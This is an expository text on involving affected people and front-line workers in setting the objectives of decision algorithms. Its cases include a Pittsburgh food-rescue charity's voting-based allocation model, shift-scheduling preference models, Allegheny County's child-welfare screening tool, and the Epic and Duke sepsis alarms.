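Some researchers have gone beyond collecting grades and rubrics and asked people to supply the weights for a formula that would make decisions in their own organisation. The most complete attempt was at an American food charity. Only some of the people involved were workers in the ordinary sense, but deciding who gets scarce goods and who does the driving, as they had to, is much like deciding who works which shift.

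### Twenty-three models and a vote

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whoever was convenient, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food out better, but its staff were unsure how to balance this against the extra driving.

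*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the people affected built that algorithm over the course of a year. The 23 participants were the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (A couple who volunteered together counted as one.) The people who eat the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

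The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the number of clients a recipient serves, three measures of need in the area (poverty, income and access to fresh food), the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two invented recipients and asked which should get a donation. Software then fitted a formula to the answers:

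$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

*x* lists the factors for one possible match, βᵢ holds the weights of participant *i*, and μᵢ is how good she thinks the match is. The formula has the same form as the rota's cost formula, but each participant has her own. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the method treats each judgement as μᵢ plus a random error and estimates the weights that best explain her choices. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interpret μᵢ as her view of what benefits society, not what benefits her.

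Suppose a volunteer gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A pantry in a poor district half an hour away (poverty 0.8, travel 0.5) scores 1.1. A shelter near the donor (poverty 0.3, travel 0.1) scores 0.5, so she will usually choose the pantry. With a dispatcher's weights of 1 and −2, the pantry scores −0.2 and the shelter scores 0.1, so the dispatcher will usually choose the shelter.

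In the second session, participants could write their own rules by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their fitted models. In the third session, participants saw unlabelled graphs of their fitted model and their written rules, and went through the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 who reached this session, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the written rules. For the 14 participants with complete figures, the fitted models predicted 83% of a fresh set of choices on average and the written rules 78%. This test favours the fitted models because they were trained on the same kind of question and were often the last model a participant had built.

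For each donation, every model then votes by ranking all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule turns the rankings into points. With *m* recipients, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points from each vote. Nearly all the participants thought that the number of votes people get should depend on their roles. On average, they proposed giving staff 46 votes out of 100, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The table shows how this could work for three recipients if everybody within each group agreed.

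| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | School club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | School club | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
| Donors | 11 | School club | Pantry | Shelter |

The pantry wins with 143 points, ahead of the shelter with 111 and the club with 46. If only first choices counted, the shelter would beat the pantry by 46 votes to 43. The Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable, although by Arrow's theorem it must have some defect.

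Three employees shared 46 votes and eight recipient organisations shared 24, so each employee had about as many votes as five recipients. Participants explained that staff run the operation and know all of it. A dispatcher also makes the final decision, choosing from the twelve recipients with the most points.

### The test on past donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed over five months in 2018. They used the Gini index to measure how evenly the algorithm spread the donations. The index is 0 if every recipient gets the same number and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

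| Measure | Participants' algorithm | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 42 | 68 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 20% | About 5% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $40,275 | $42,255 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor areas and still shortened the typical trip. The test measured distance rather than the travel time participants had weighed, but the two are probably close enough.

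However, the algorithm was compared with overworked dispatchers making choices by telephone. According to Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, the dispatchers' uneven pattern came from habits such as remembering whoever had taken food recently, not from a deliberate policy. Choosing eligible recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more even than the participants' algorithm, so beating the dispatchers on evenness takes very little design. A competent developer might have quickly written a formula that ranked recipients by distance, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, but nobody tested one like that. The results therefore show that an explicit formula can outperform hurried human choices, but not that participation produced a better formula than a designer would have written.

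The simulation also didn't account for pantries that don't answer the phone or that turn down a donation, although it did exclude recipients that were closed or couldn't take a type of food. Some of the dispatchers' longer trips may have come from having to try several places.

The best sign of a content effect is that the process exposed a mistaken assumption. Staff had believed that volunteers would care most about short trips. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight, and one employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained. If staff had written the formula alone, they would probably have built that belief into it.

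Eight participants came to think better of the charity, in some cases because they now saw how hard its decisions were. But a volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and access to food learned that staff gave these little weight, and trusted the charity less as a result. Participation can evidently reduce acceptance when it reveals a real disagreement.

### What the charity deployed

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues planned to put the system into use, but the tool that dispatchers eventually got is simpler. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, introduced it as Suggested Nonprofits some time after October 2023. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Min Kyung Lee and another researcher helped identify the factors it uses.

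Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention personal models or a vote in its account of the tool, so the tool seems to have kept some of the participants' factors but not their weights. The tool also has no measure of need in the surrounding area. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include food insecurity, but the figures have geographical gaps, and using them would have made the tool work less well for some partners. National census figures on poverty, which the participants' models used, might have worked instead in the United States.

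The reasoning in the mathematical models suggests that leaving need out could matter more than getting its weight somewhat wrong. The Pittsburgh participants had no authority to insist that need be included, and a platform that serves many cities has a good reason to prefer factors that work in all of them. The lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says that the tool helps experienced staff spread donations to newer or underserved recipients and makes training new staff easier. Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for how evenly donations now go out, so it's unclear whether the improvement in the simulation carried over to practice.

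### How the method changes the answer

One of the charity's three employees produced two conflicting models, one from rules she wrote and one from her comparisons of cases. Her rules favoured recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty, but in the comparisons she favoured short trips, because the cases reminded her of the practical problems of a working day. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, although she liked how writing rules made her think beyond operations. She had about 15% of all the votes, so the method used to build her model could have changed where the food went.

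It isn't obvious which model was more faithful. People can write down a principle without considering what following it would require them to give up. Comparisons show them these trade-offs, but their answers also reflect habit, and the dispatchers' habits were part of what the charity wanted to change. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though the fitted model had predicted 90% of his new choices and the rules only 76%. Accuracy can't settle which model was more faithful, because it measures how well a model reproduces a person's comparisons, and the director didn't trust his.

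The formula also limited what people could express. Several participants preferred medium-sized recipients to small or large ones, but a single weight on size can only favour larger recipients or smaller ones. Adding squared terms captured the shape of these preferences better but predicted choices slightly worse, probably because each person had answered too few questions to estimate the extra weights. People had also said in the interviews that it mattered how quickly a recipient could hand out the food, but the final eight factors don't include this.

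Only 15 of the 23 participants finished all the individual sessions. The other eight, including four of the six donors, dropped out when their schedules or jobs changed. Their models still cast about a fifth of the votes, although these participants never compared two versions and chose one. Anyone who plans to have shift workers review an objective every few months should expect similar losses, and the people with the least predictable hours will probably drop out first.

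### Shift workers and their schedules

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, applied the same approach to paid work. They recruited 25 shift workers, mostly in fast food and shops, who earned about $14 an hour on average. Each worker built one model of the schedules she wanted and another of how a manager should decide who gets a shift. The workers first rated the importance of each factor, then made about 30 comparisons for each model. Their answers produced weights that a scheduler could use, whereas the Danish employees in the self-rostering trials had only chosen shifts.

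| | Own schedule | Fair management |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Kind of shift, total hours, weekdays only, weekdays and weekends, same days each week, same number of days | Reliability, performance, too few hours, limited availability, too few preferred shifts, volunteering, seniority |
| Agreement between workers | Almost every factor came top for somebody | Mostly reliability and performance first, seniority and volunteering last |
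| Choices the fitted model predicted | 55.6% | 84.0% |
| Workers who chose the fitted weights over their own ratings | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Students often wanted weekends and parents wanted weekdays, but a scheduler can accommodate these differences by giving each person separate weights. A workplace needs a common rule mainly when two people want the same shift, and workers agreed most about how to handle those cases.

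The accuracy of the schedule models is more worrying. On average they did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Yet 15 workers chose theirs as the better account of what they wanted, and the researchers observed that workers judged a model more by whether its weights looked right than by its accuracy. The 15 may have had more accurate models than the rest, but a worker's approval is weak evidence that a model will predict her choices. Lee, Nigam and colleagues found schedule preferences more complex than they had expected, and suggest that future models allow for conditions. For example, a late shift may be fine unless it comes before an early one, and a model with a separate weight for each factor can't capture that.

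The six schedule factors also leave out how much notice a worker gets, even though Lee, Nigam and colleagues report that employers commonly extend, cancel or add shifts with less than 24 hours' notice, and that unpredictable hours harm workers. The researchers had interviewed nine workers and two managers to help choose the factors, so even a list that draws on workers' experience can omit something that harms them.

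The agreement about fairness also calls for some caution. The workers thought that reliable and productive colleagues should get shifts first, which is also how most managers in an earlier survey allocated hours. They may really believe this, or they may have learnt to see their employers' rule as natural. As they compared cases, they gave somewhat more weight to need. One worker first thought that performance was really important, but came to think that the number of hours somebody already had mattered a little more. Participants gave little weight to constraints on availability, such as childcare, perhaps because they found this factor unfamiliar.

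The researchers also interviewed three managers from fast-food restaurants, who made their schedules by hand and welcomed the idea of having this information. All three leaned towards satisfying everyone's preferences about equally over maximising total satisfaction. But none of them used the models to make a real rota, so the study can't show whether anyone would have worked better hours.

### Gig work, hotels and more general methods

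Lee, Nigam and colleagues suggest using such models in gig work, where there is no human manager to learn what a driver likes. Their example is a ride service that uses drivers' preferences to choose among drivers who are about equally far from a passenger. A company could easily accept this, because drivers' preferences would count only when its own objective gave it little reason to choose one driver over another.

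Co-design lets workers propose changes instead of weighting a list of factors. Zhang and colleagues (2022) used it with gig workers, and Spektor and colleagues (2023) with hotel workers. Workers can propose something that no existing factor measures, such as a right to refuse a task without a penalty. But somebody then has to turn the proposal into a constraint or a term in the formula, and the workers may have no say at that stage.

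More recent work has tried to make the mathematics reusable. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, give each stakeholder a separate reward function and combine it with a prediction of what each action would lead to. When there is a fixed list of possible outcomes, stakeholder *i*'s expected reward from action *a* in situation *x* is

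$$E_i(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x, a)\, q_i(x, a, o)$$

*P* is the predicted probability of outcome *o*, and *qᵢ* is how desirable the stakeholder finds that outcome, from 0 to 1. A compromise rule then determines the action. Suppose one rota has an expected reward of 0.9 for nurses and 0.4 for patients, and another has 0.6 for both. The first rota is best under a rule that maximises the total reward, by 1.3 to 1.2, while the second is best under a rule that maximises the lowest reward.

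The framework tries several compromise rules and keeps the one that scores best on measures the user has chosen. In a hospital the user would presumably be the management or its supplier, who could settle the conflict between nurses and patients by choosing those measures, without discussing it with either group. The rewards can also be synthetic, so developers could represent nurses without asking any of them. In two case studies the framework did better than systems that only predict outcomes. As with the food charity, this is a weaker test than a comparison with a formula in which a designer had accounted for the same conflicts.

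### Whether people have stable preferences to elicit

All these methods work best when people give the same answer to the same question from one week to the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by asking members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order.

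In the larger of the two experiments, with 52 participants in the final analysis, answers to the three easy pairs were at least 99% stable. On the three difficult pairs, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

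Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| An artificial participant who always follows one fixed rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

The true gap between the first two rows, which compare how much people agree with themselves and with others, is probably wider than six points. A gap that small would be a problem for anyone who wants to give each nurse a personal formula. But the last row shows that models can disagree even when the participant's rule never changes, because 60 answers are too few to determine it. That could account for more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions. The models of different people used all their sessions, so this problem should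 have affected them less. Still, the food charity's participants answered only 40 to 50 questions in their first session, about more factors, so their early models may have been at least as unreliable.

How much this matters depends on whose interests are at stake. A nurse who wavers between two rotas for herself because they seem about equally good loses little whichever she gets. But the two kidney patients have a great deal to lose, however evenly matched they look to the person choosing. Colleagues also have something to lose, though less, when one worker's weights decide which of them works at Christmas.

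A vote among many models can also cancel out random inconsistencies in people's judgements. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it copes well with noisy estimates. But a vote can't correct an error that everyone shares. If comparing cases makes most people think about travel time, as it did for the charity's employee, adding participants will only make the result look more certain.

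These experiments are limited as evidence about workers because the participants were choosing for imaginary patients and had nothing at stake. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might give different results. A nurse who has worked nights for ten years can probably say whether she wants more of them, although the poor accuracy of the shift workers' models suggests that experience doesn't make every preference easy to capture.

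### Forming a view as part of the process

Interviews on the same subject suggest some reasons for the changes. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain aloud how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their minds, while explaining, about whether a factor was relevant. One of them first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their judgements.

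Half the participants also used factors in ways that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached the five to ten years that people on dialysis can expect to live. Many said that weighing the factors best described how they had decided, but they could say only which factors mattered more, not by how much. Nurses may well think about rotas in the same way. They might find one late shift before an early one a nuisance, but a third in the same week unacceptable. So some judgements that look inconsistent under a fitted model may follow a consistent rule that the formula is too simple to express.

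Defenders of participation can reply that the process is often working as it should when workers change their minds, and that workers should therefore be asked more than once. People who have never had a choice have had little reason to form a preference. One of the shift workers said her employer gave her no options and her schedule was "usually just handed" to her. Another first rated total hours among her most important factors, but after the comparisons she agreed with a model that ranked total hours second from last and working only on weekdays first. She planned to use what she had learned when she next talked to her manager. The Norwegian metalworkers were in a similar position in the early 1970s, when their union had no settled goals that a survey could have collected.

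The reply is a good one, but it needs a way to tell learning from wavering. Someone who has learned something should settle on the new answer and be able to say what changed her mind, whereas someone who is wavering will go back and forth. A single stability score doesn't separate them, because a person who switches once and sticks to it can score the same as one who switches repeatedly. It helps to repeat a question within a session as well as on different days, since few people learn much in half an hour. Boerstler and colleagues did this in their larger experiment, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses the same design with another set of kidney patients.

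The reply also means that whoever runs the process has more influence. If nurses form their views while answering questions, those views depend partly on the list of factors, the examples and the order of the sessions, most of which researchers have chosen so far. The charity's participants had some protection, because those who stayed could see two models of themselves and argue with both. A hospital could go further by asking its nurses again after a month and running the scheduler with both the old weights and the new ones. The change of mind does no harm if the two rotas hardly differ, and if they differ a lot, the nurses can compare the rotas, which is easier than comparing weights.

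## Systems in use: where front-line workers and the built-in target disagree

A nurse who has worked under a scheduler for a year can object to rotas she has worked, whereas most elicitation studies ask about hypothetical ones. Several public agencies and hospitals have used prediction systems long enough for front-line staff to form such objections. Usually someone else chose what the system predicts, and the staff kept making decisions by their own standard. Records of those decisions give some indication of whose standard was better.

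### Predicting a child's removal from home

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reporting suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every report classed as abuse. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score. The county's managers started the project. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), they issued a request for proposals in 2014 and selected a team from Auckland University of Technology.

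The current tool estimates

$$P(\text{court-ordered removal within two years} \mid \text{investigation},\ x)$$

where *x* stands for the county's records on everybody named in the report, including past reports and contact with the courts and the jail. The screener sees the result as a score from 1 to 20. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a score above 17, with at least one child aged 16 or under, makes investigation the default. A supervisor can still overrule it.

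The county wanted such a tool because screeners had little guidance on how to use the records they could already look up, and nobody could check whether they had looked. Screeners also never learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

Removal is a proxy for serious harm. The developers of a similar tool in Colorado chose it because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records, as Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?*

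### What the call screeners look for

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine of Allegheny's call screeners and four supervisors. They mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some thought a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for their decision. Others were willing to consider longer-term risk but didn't know how to combine it with the allegation in front of them. One worker pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child.

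The workers also knew things the records didn't show. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and every report can raise the score. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the family. The workers overruled the tool in both cases.

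Screeners have had some effect on the model's design. In 2018, after they asked for the model to take allegations into account, the developers added broad categories such as "caregiver substance abuse" to its features. But the model still predicted removal, and a category can't show that a caller seems to be acting out of spite.

The county told staff little about how the model worked, to keep them from manipulating the score. Staff investigated anyway, for instance by calculating a score with and without a particular relative. Their guesses were often right, but several thought that more people on a report meant a higher score, whereas extra children lower it.

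Some workers also felt pressure to agree with the tool. They had heard that an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and they had to justify each override in writing. They said that when they criticised a score, they were usually told why it was right. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the tool, then did so while the researchers watched.

Workers elsewhere seem less troubled. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. But they did not object to such tools on principle.

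### Two comparisons of racial disparity

Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions between 2016 and 2018 with the decisions that would have followed from the tool alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more were investigated. It concluded that workers had roughly halved the tool's racial gap.

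The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several ID numbers for the same child, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and White children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
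| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool: Black and White children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| "Accurate" decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| "Accurate" decisions, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The corrected data still showed a smaller racial gap under the workers than under the tool alone, but the finding about accuracy reversed. The tool alone would also have investigated about 59% of these children, compared with 47% for the workers, so the two policies differ in how many families they investigate as well as which ones. That difference doesn't explain away the smaller gap, since a Black child would have been 1.36 times as likely as a White child to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times under the workers.

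GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who dismissed a parent's ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present. If Black parents are more likely to have old records like this, ignoring them might be one way workers narrow the racial gap, whether or not they are thinking about race.

But the tool never made decisions alone, and the county never intended it to. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after its introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to select a report for investigation if it involved a Black child. Among children with the same estimated risk of future maltreatment, the gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points.

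This is evidence that the workers' own practice was biased. After the county introduced the tool, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, which usually triggered the default to investigate, so some of the pressure the screeners resented may have made their decisions fairer.

The two results are compatible, since workers and the tool together could have produced the smallest gap, but both are open to dispute. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool they were evaluating. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues show that the gap between Black and White children narrowed only slightly after the tool arrived, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of reports, covered only a year and a half before the launch, and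 did not adjust for other changes. Any of these choices could explain why their result differs.

### Why the records can't show who was right

Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. However, the decision itself affects whether these events happen.

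Suppose the tool recommends investigations for 100 children and the screeners decide against all of them. Courts later remove ten of the children after new reports. Measured by removals, the screeners were right about 90 and the tool about ten. But if investigators had visited all 100 families immediately, courts might have removed 30 children. The tool's forecast was about that situation, which nobody can observe because the visits never took place.

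Even with the missing number, we couldn't tell which target was better. It would measure how well each side predicted removals, which the screeners weren't trying to do. Some of the 30 children might also have been better off at home.

A technical fault provided a somewhat better test by giving some families wrong scores for more than a year after the launch. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They evidently had information that let them detect mistakes, though an error in calculating the score is different from a badly chosen target.

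Workers' judgements could also become part of the target. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes training a model on the decisions on which experts are consistent, as well as on recorded outcomes, and tries this on child-maltreatment hotline data. The model could then learn some of what the outcomes leave out. It would also learn any bias the experts share, and Allegheny's screeners seem to have shared one.

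### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills had better evidence, because they ran an experiment and measured an outcome that was neither the workers' target nor the tool's. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see risk scores only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers tracked their later hospital visits across the state.

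Like Allegheny's tool, this one predicted removal within two years, mostly from a family's past contact with the agency. Its inputs included nothing about the current allegation. The teams didn't have to follow the score or even look at it, though they recorded it in at least 73% of cases.

Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, though this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Hospital visits are a proxy for harm, but they are much closer to what everyone wants from child protection than a count of removals is.

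The teams did this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also think the workers were judging how much good a visit would do, which is different from what the score measured.

Suppose one family has a long history and a 40% chance of serious harm to a child, which an investigation would reduce to 38%. A second family has a 15% chance, which an investigation would reduce to 5%. A tool that predicts risk ranks the first family higher, but investigating the second would prevent five times as much harm. A screener who thinks the first family already has all the help the agency can offer may have good reason to ignore a score of 20.

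Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They inferred this from the data because a trial in which the tool made the decisions alone was neither legal nor practical. The results also weaken the argument of workers who want no tool at all. In the group without scores, children whom the tool would have rated as high-risk later suffered more harm, so history matters even when the current allegation sounds minor.

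The trial therefore supports giving workers a prediction and letting them overrule it. It didn't test a model whose target workers had specified. A model that predicted immediate safety, or the benefit of a visit, might have helped them more than the one they had, or less.

### What is worth predicting in a Danish job centre

In Denmark, caseworkers discussed the target before anyone built the system. For *Shifting Concepts of Value*, Møller, Shklovski and Hildebrandt (2020) ran design workshops with caseworkers, data scientists and system developers on decision support for job placement. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the data scientists were fixed on predicting each person's risk of long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support.

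Long-term unemployment is an attractive target for data scientists because the outcome is already in the records and matters to the state. But like the risk of removal, it doesn't measure how much a person would benefit from help. A training course may do nothing for someone with an 80% chance of staying unemployed and a great deal for someone with a 40% chance. A caseworker also can't tell from the prediction what to do for a person she may already know is in difficulty.

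Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) continued this work in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, with a workshop for 35 caseworkers from several public services and interviews with five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers saw value in AI that would help them show management that a case needed extra resources, or back up their reasoning to an unemployed person when they assigned a job placement programme. They also described writing up a case as joint work between colleagues, which a system designed around one caseworker and one client would miss.

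These are useful objections to the original target, and a designer working only from unemployment records would probably have missed them. But workshops can't show whether the caseworkers' alternative would get anybody into work sooner. A tool that helps caseworkers argue for extra resources might also favour clients they like, or those best at explaining their problems. And unemployed people, who have the most at stake, might not welcome a tool that strengthens the caseworker's side in a disagreement about a programme.

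### Two hospital alarms for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treated early. Hospitals therefore use software that monitors electronic records and raises an alarm. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic record systems, developed one widely used model. Duke University's hospital system developed another, Sepsis Watch, with its own clinicians and introduced it in late 2018.

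Sepsis has no single agreed definition, so someone has to choose one before a model can predict it. The first version of Epic's model relied on diagnosis codes and treated the time when clinicians intervened as the start of the illness, so it learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Duke's team defined sepsis as a combination of signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture, and evidence of a failing organ.

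*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. At a commonly used setting, the model raised alarms for 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not already been treated in time by clinicians.

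Sepsis Watch has done far better in its published tests. In 2025, Valan and colleagues reported values from 0.906 to 0.960 in four emergency departments run by another American hospital group, Summa Health. The two systems differ in many ways besides the clinicians' definition, so the better results can't be credited to the definition alone.

| | Epic's first model | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Three health systems | Duke's own patients |
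| Type of model | A fairly simple regression | A deep-learning model |
| Patients in the tests above | Hospital inpatients | Emergency-department patients, most of them at low risk |
| Definition used in the test | The Michigan researchers' | Based on Duke's |
| Who acts on an alarm | Varies between hospitals | At Duke, specialist nurses who check the record and telephone the doctor |

The fourth row matters most here because the Michigan team tested Epic's model against a target it had not been trained to predict, while Sepsis Watch was tested against a version of its own target. Duke's definition also depends on clinicians' habits, since it counts a patient as septic only if somebody ordered a blood culture. A case that nobody suspected therefore can't appear in the data.

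In a later study of Epic's sepsis model, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that it scored 0.87 when they included predictions from the entire hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have based its warnings on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

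Epic released a revised version in 2022 with a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. Both changes brought it closer to Duke's approach. But even the first version could be useful when its alarms reached staff who could act on them. In a randomized trial of about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland, those whose alarms went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics around 40 minutes sooner than the others (Tarabichi et al., 2022). A good procedure for responding to alarms may therefore help patients more than a better target would if staff ignored the alarms.

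At Duke, that procedure depended heavily on nurses. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) describe how nurses timed their calls to suit busy doctors and learned to pass on a machine's warning without seeming to question a doctor's competence. This work was essential, but the people who planned the system missed much of it. A hospital can involve clinicians in developing a tool and still overlook some of the work it requires of them.

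### The Aarhus framework and its cases

The Allegheny screeners, the Danish caseworkers and the Duke nurses each had some influence, over different parts of a system. The Participatory AI framework of Elmqvist and colleagues, who mostly work at Aarhus University in Denmark, helps to identify which parts. It has five principles, all from the Scandinavian tradition:

- Mutual learning between designers and the people who will use the system.
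- Future alternatives, which means treating the direction of technology as open and exploring several possibilities.
- Artifact ecologies, the existing tools and routines that any new system has to fit.
- Empowerment and mediation, or building tools that strengthen groups of people instead of dictating to them.
- Emancipatory practices and democracy, since design can favour some interests over others.

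The framework applies these principles to four design challenges that AI raises. The table shows how the challenges came up in two of its five case studies, in manufacturing and agriculture.

| Challenge | Why it is hard | Quality control at LEGO | Weather forecasts for farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Behaviour comes from data and feedback, so it is hard to predict or contest | The system needed extra training on parts that look almost symmetrical | Farmers look 8 to 12 hours ahead, while racing teams want every minute of the next three hours |
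| Multiple kinds of data from many places | People can't easily trace where their data goes | Camera images have to work with design drawings and a quality database | The weather stations stand in farmers' fields, but the company owns them and the data |
| Emergent behaviour | Nobody can specify every output in advance | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Human augmentation | Somebody has to decide how much to automate | Arrows show where to measure, and the worker does the measuring | Not discussed |

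At LEGO, researchers built a camera system that recognises a part and shows quality-control workers where to measure it. In workshops, the workers turned down augmented-reality glasses and asked for ordinary displays, and the prototype used a screen set into the table. The researchers also learned in the workshops that many errors came from nearly symmetrical parts, so they generated more training images of those. The workers thus influenced what the model learned to do well, but the researchers alone chose the technical methods. Nobody followed the workers over time to see whether they made fewer mistakes.

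In the agricultural case, a start-up that sells very local weather forecasts held workshops with farmers and put one on its advisory board. Its maps showed probabilities, so they looked blurred beside the sharp weather maps farmers were used to. The forecasts were more accurate, but farmers were likely to think them worse, so the company chose a design somewhere in between. That may have been sensible, since farmers don't benefit from a forecast they ignore, but users' expectations also made the display less faithful to the model's output.

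Elmqvist and colleagues say the cases illustrate the framework and aren't evidence for it. Every case had to be familiar to one of the authors and include some participation, so the selection can't show how often participation works. Across the cases, they found that researchers typically kept the technical decisions, including the choice of what to optimise. The school project in which students label sentences is a partial exception. The Pittsburgh food charity's participants had more influence over an objective than anyone at LEGO or on the farms.

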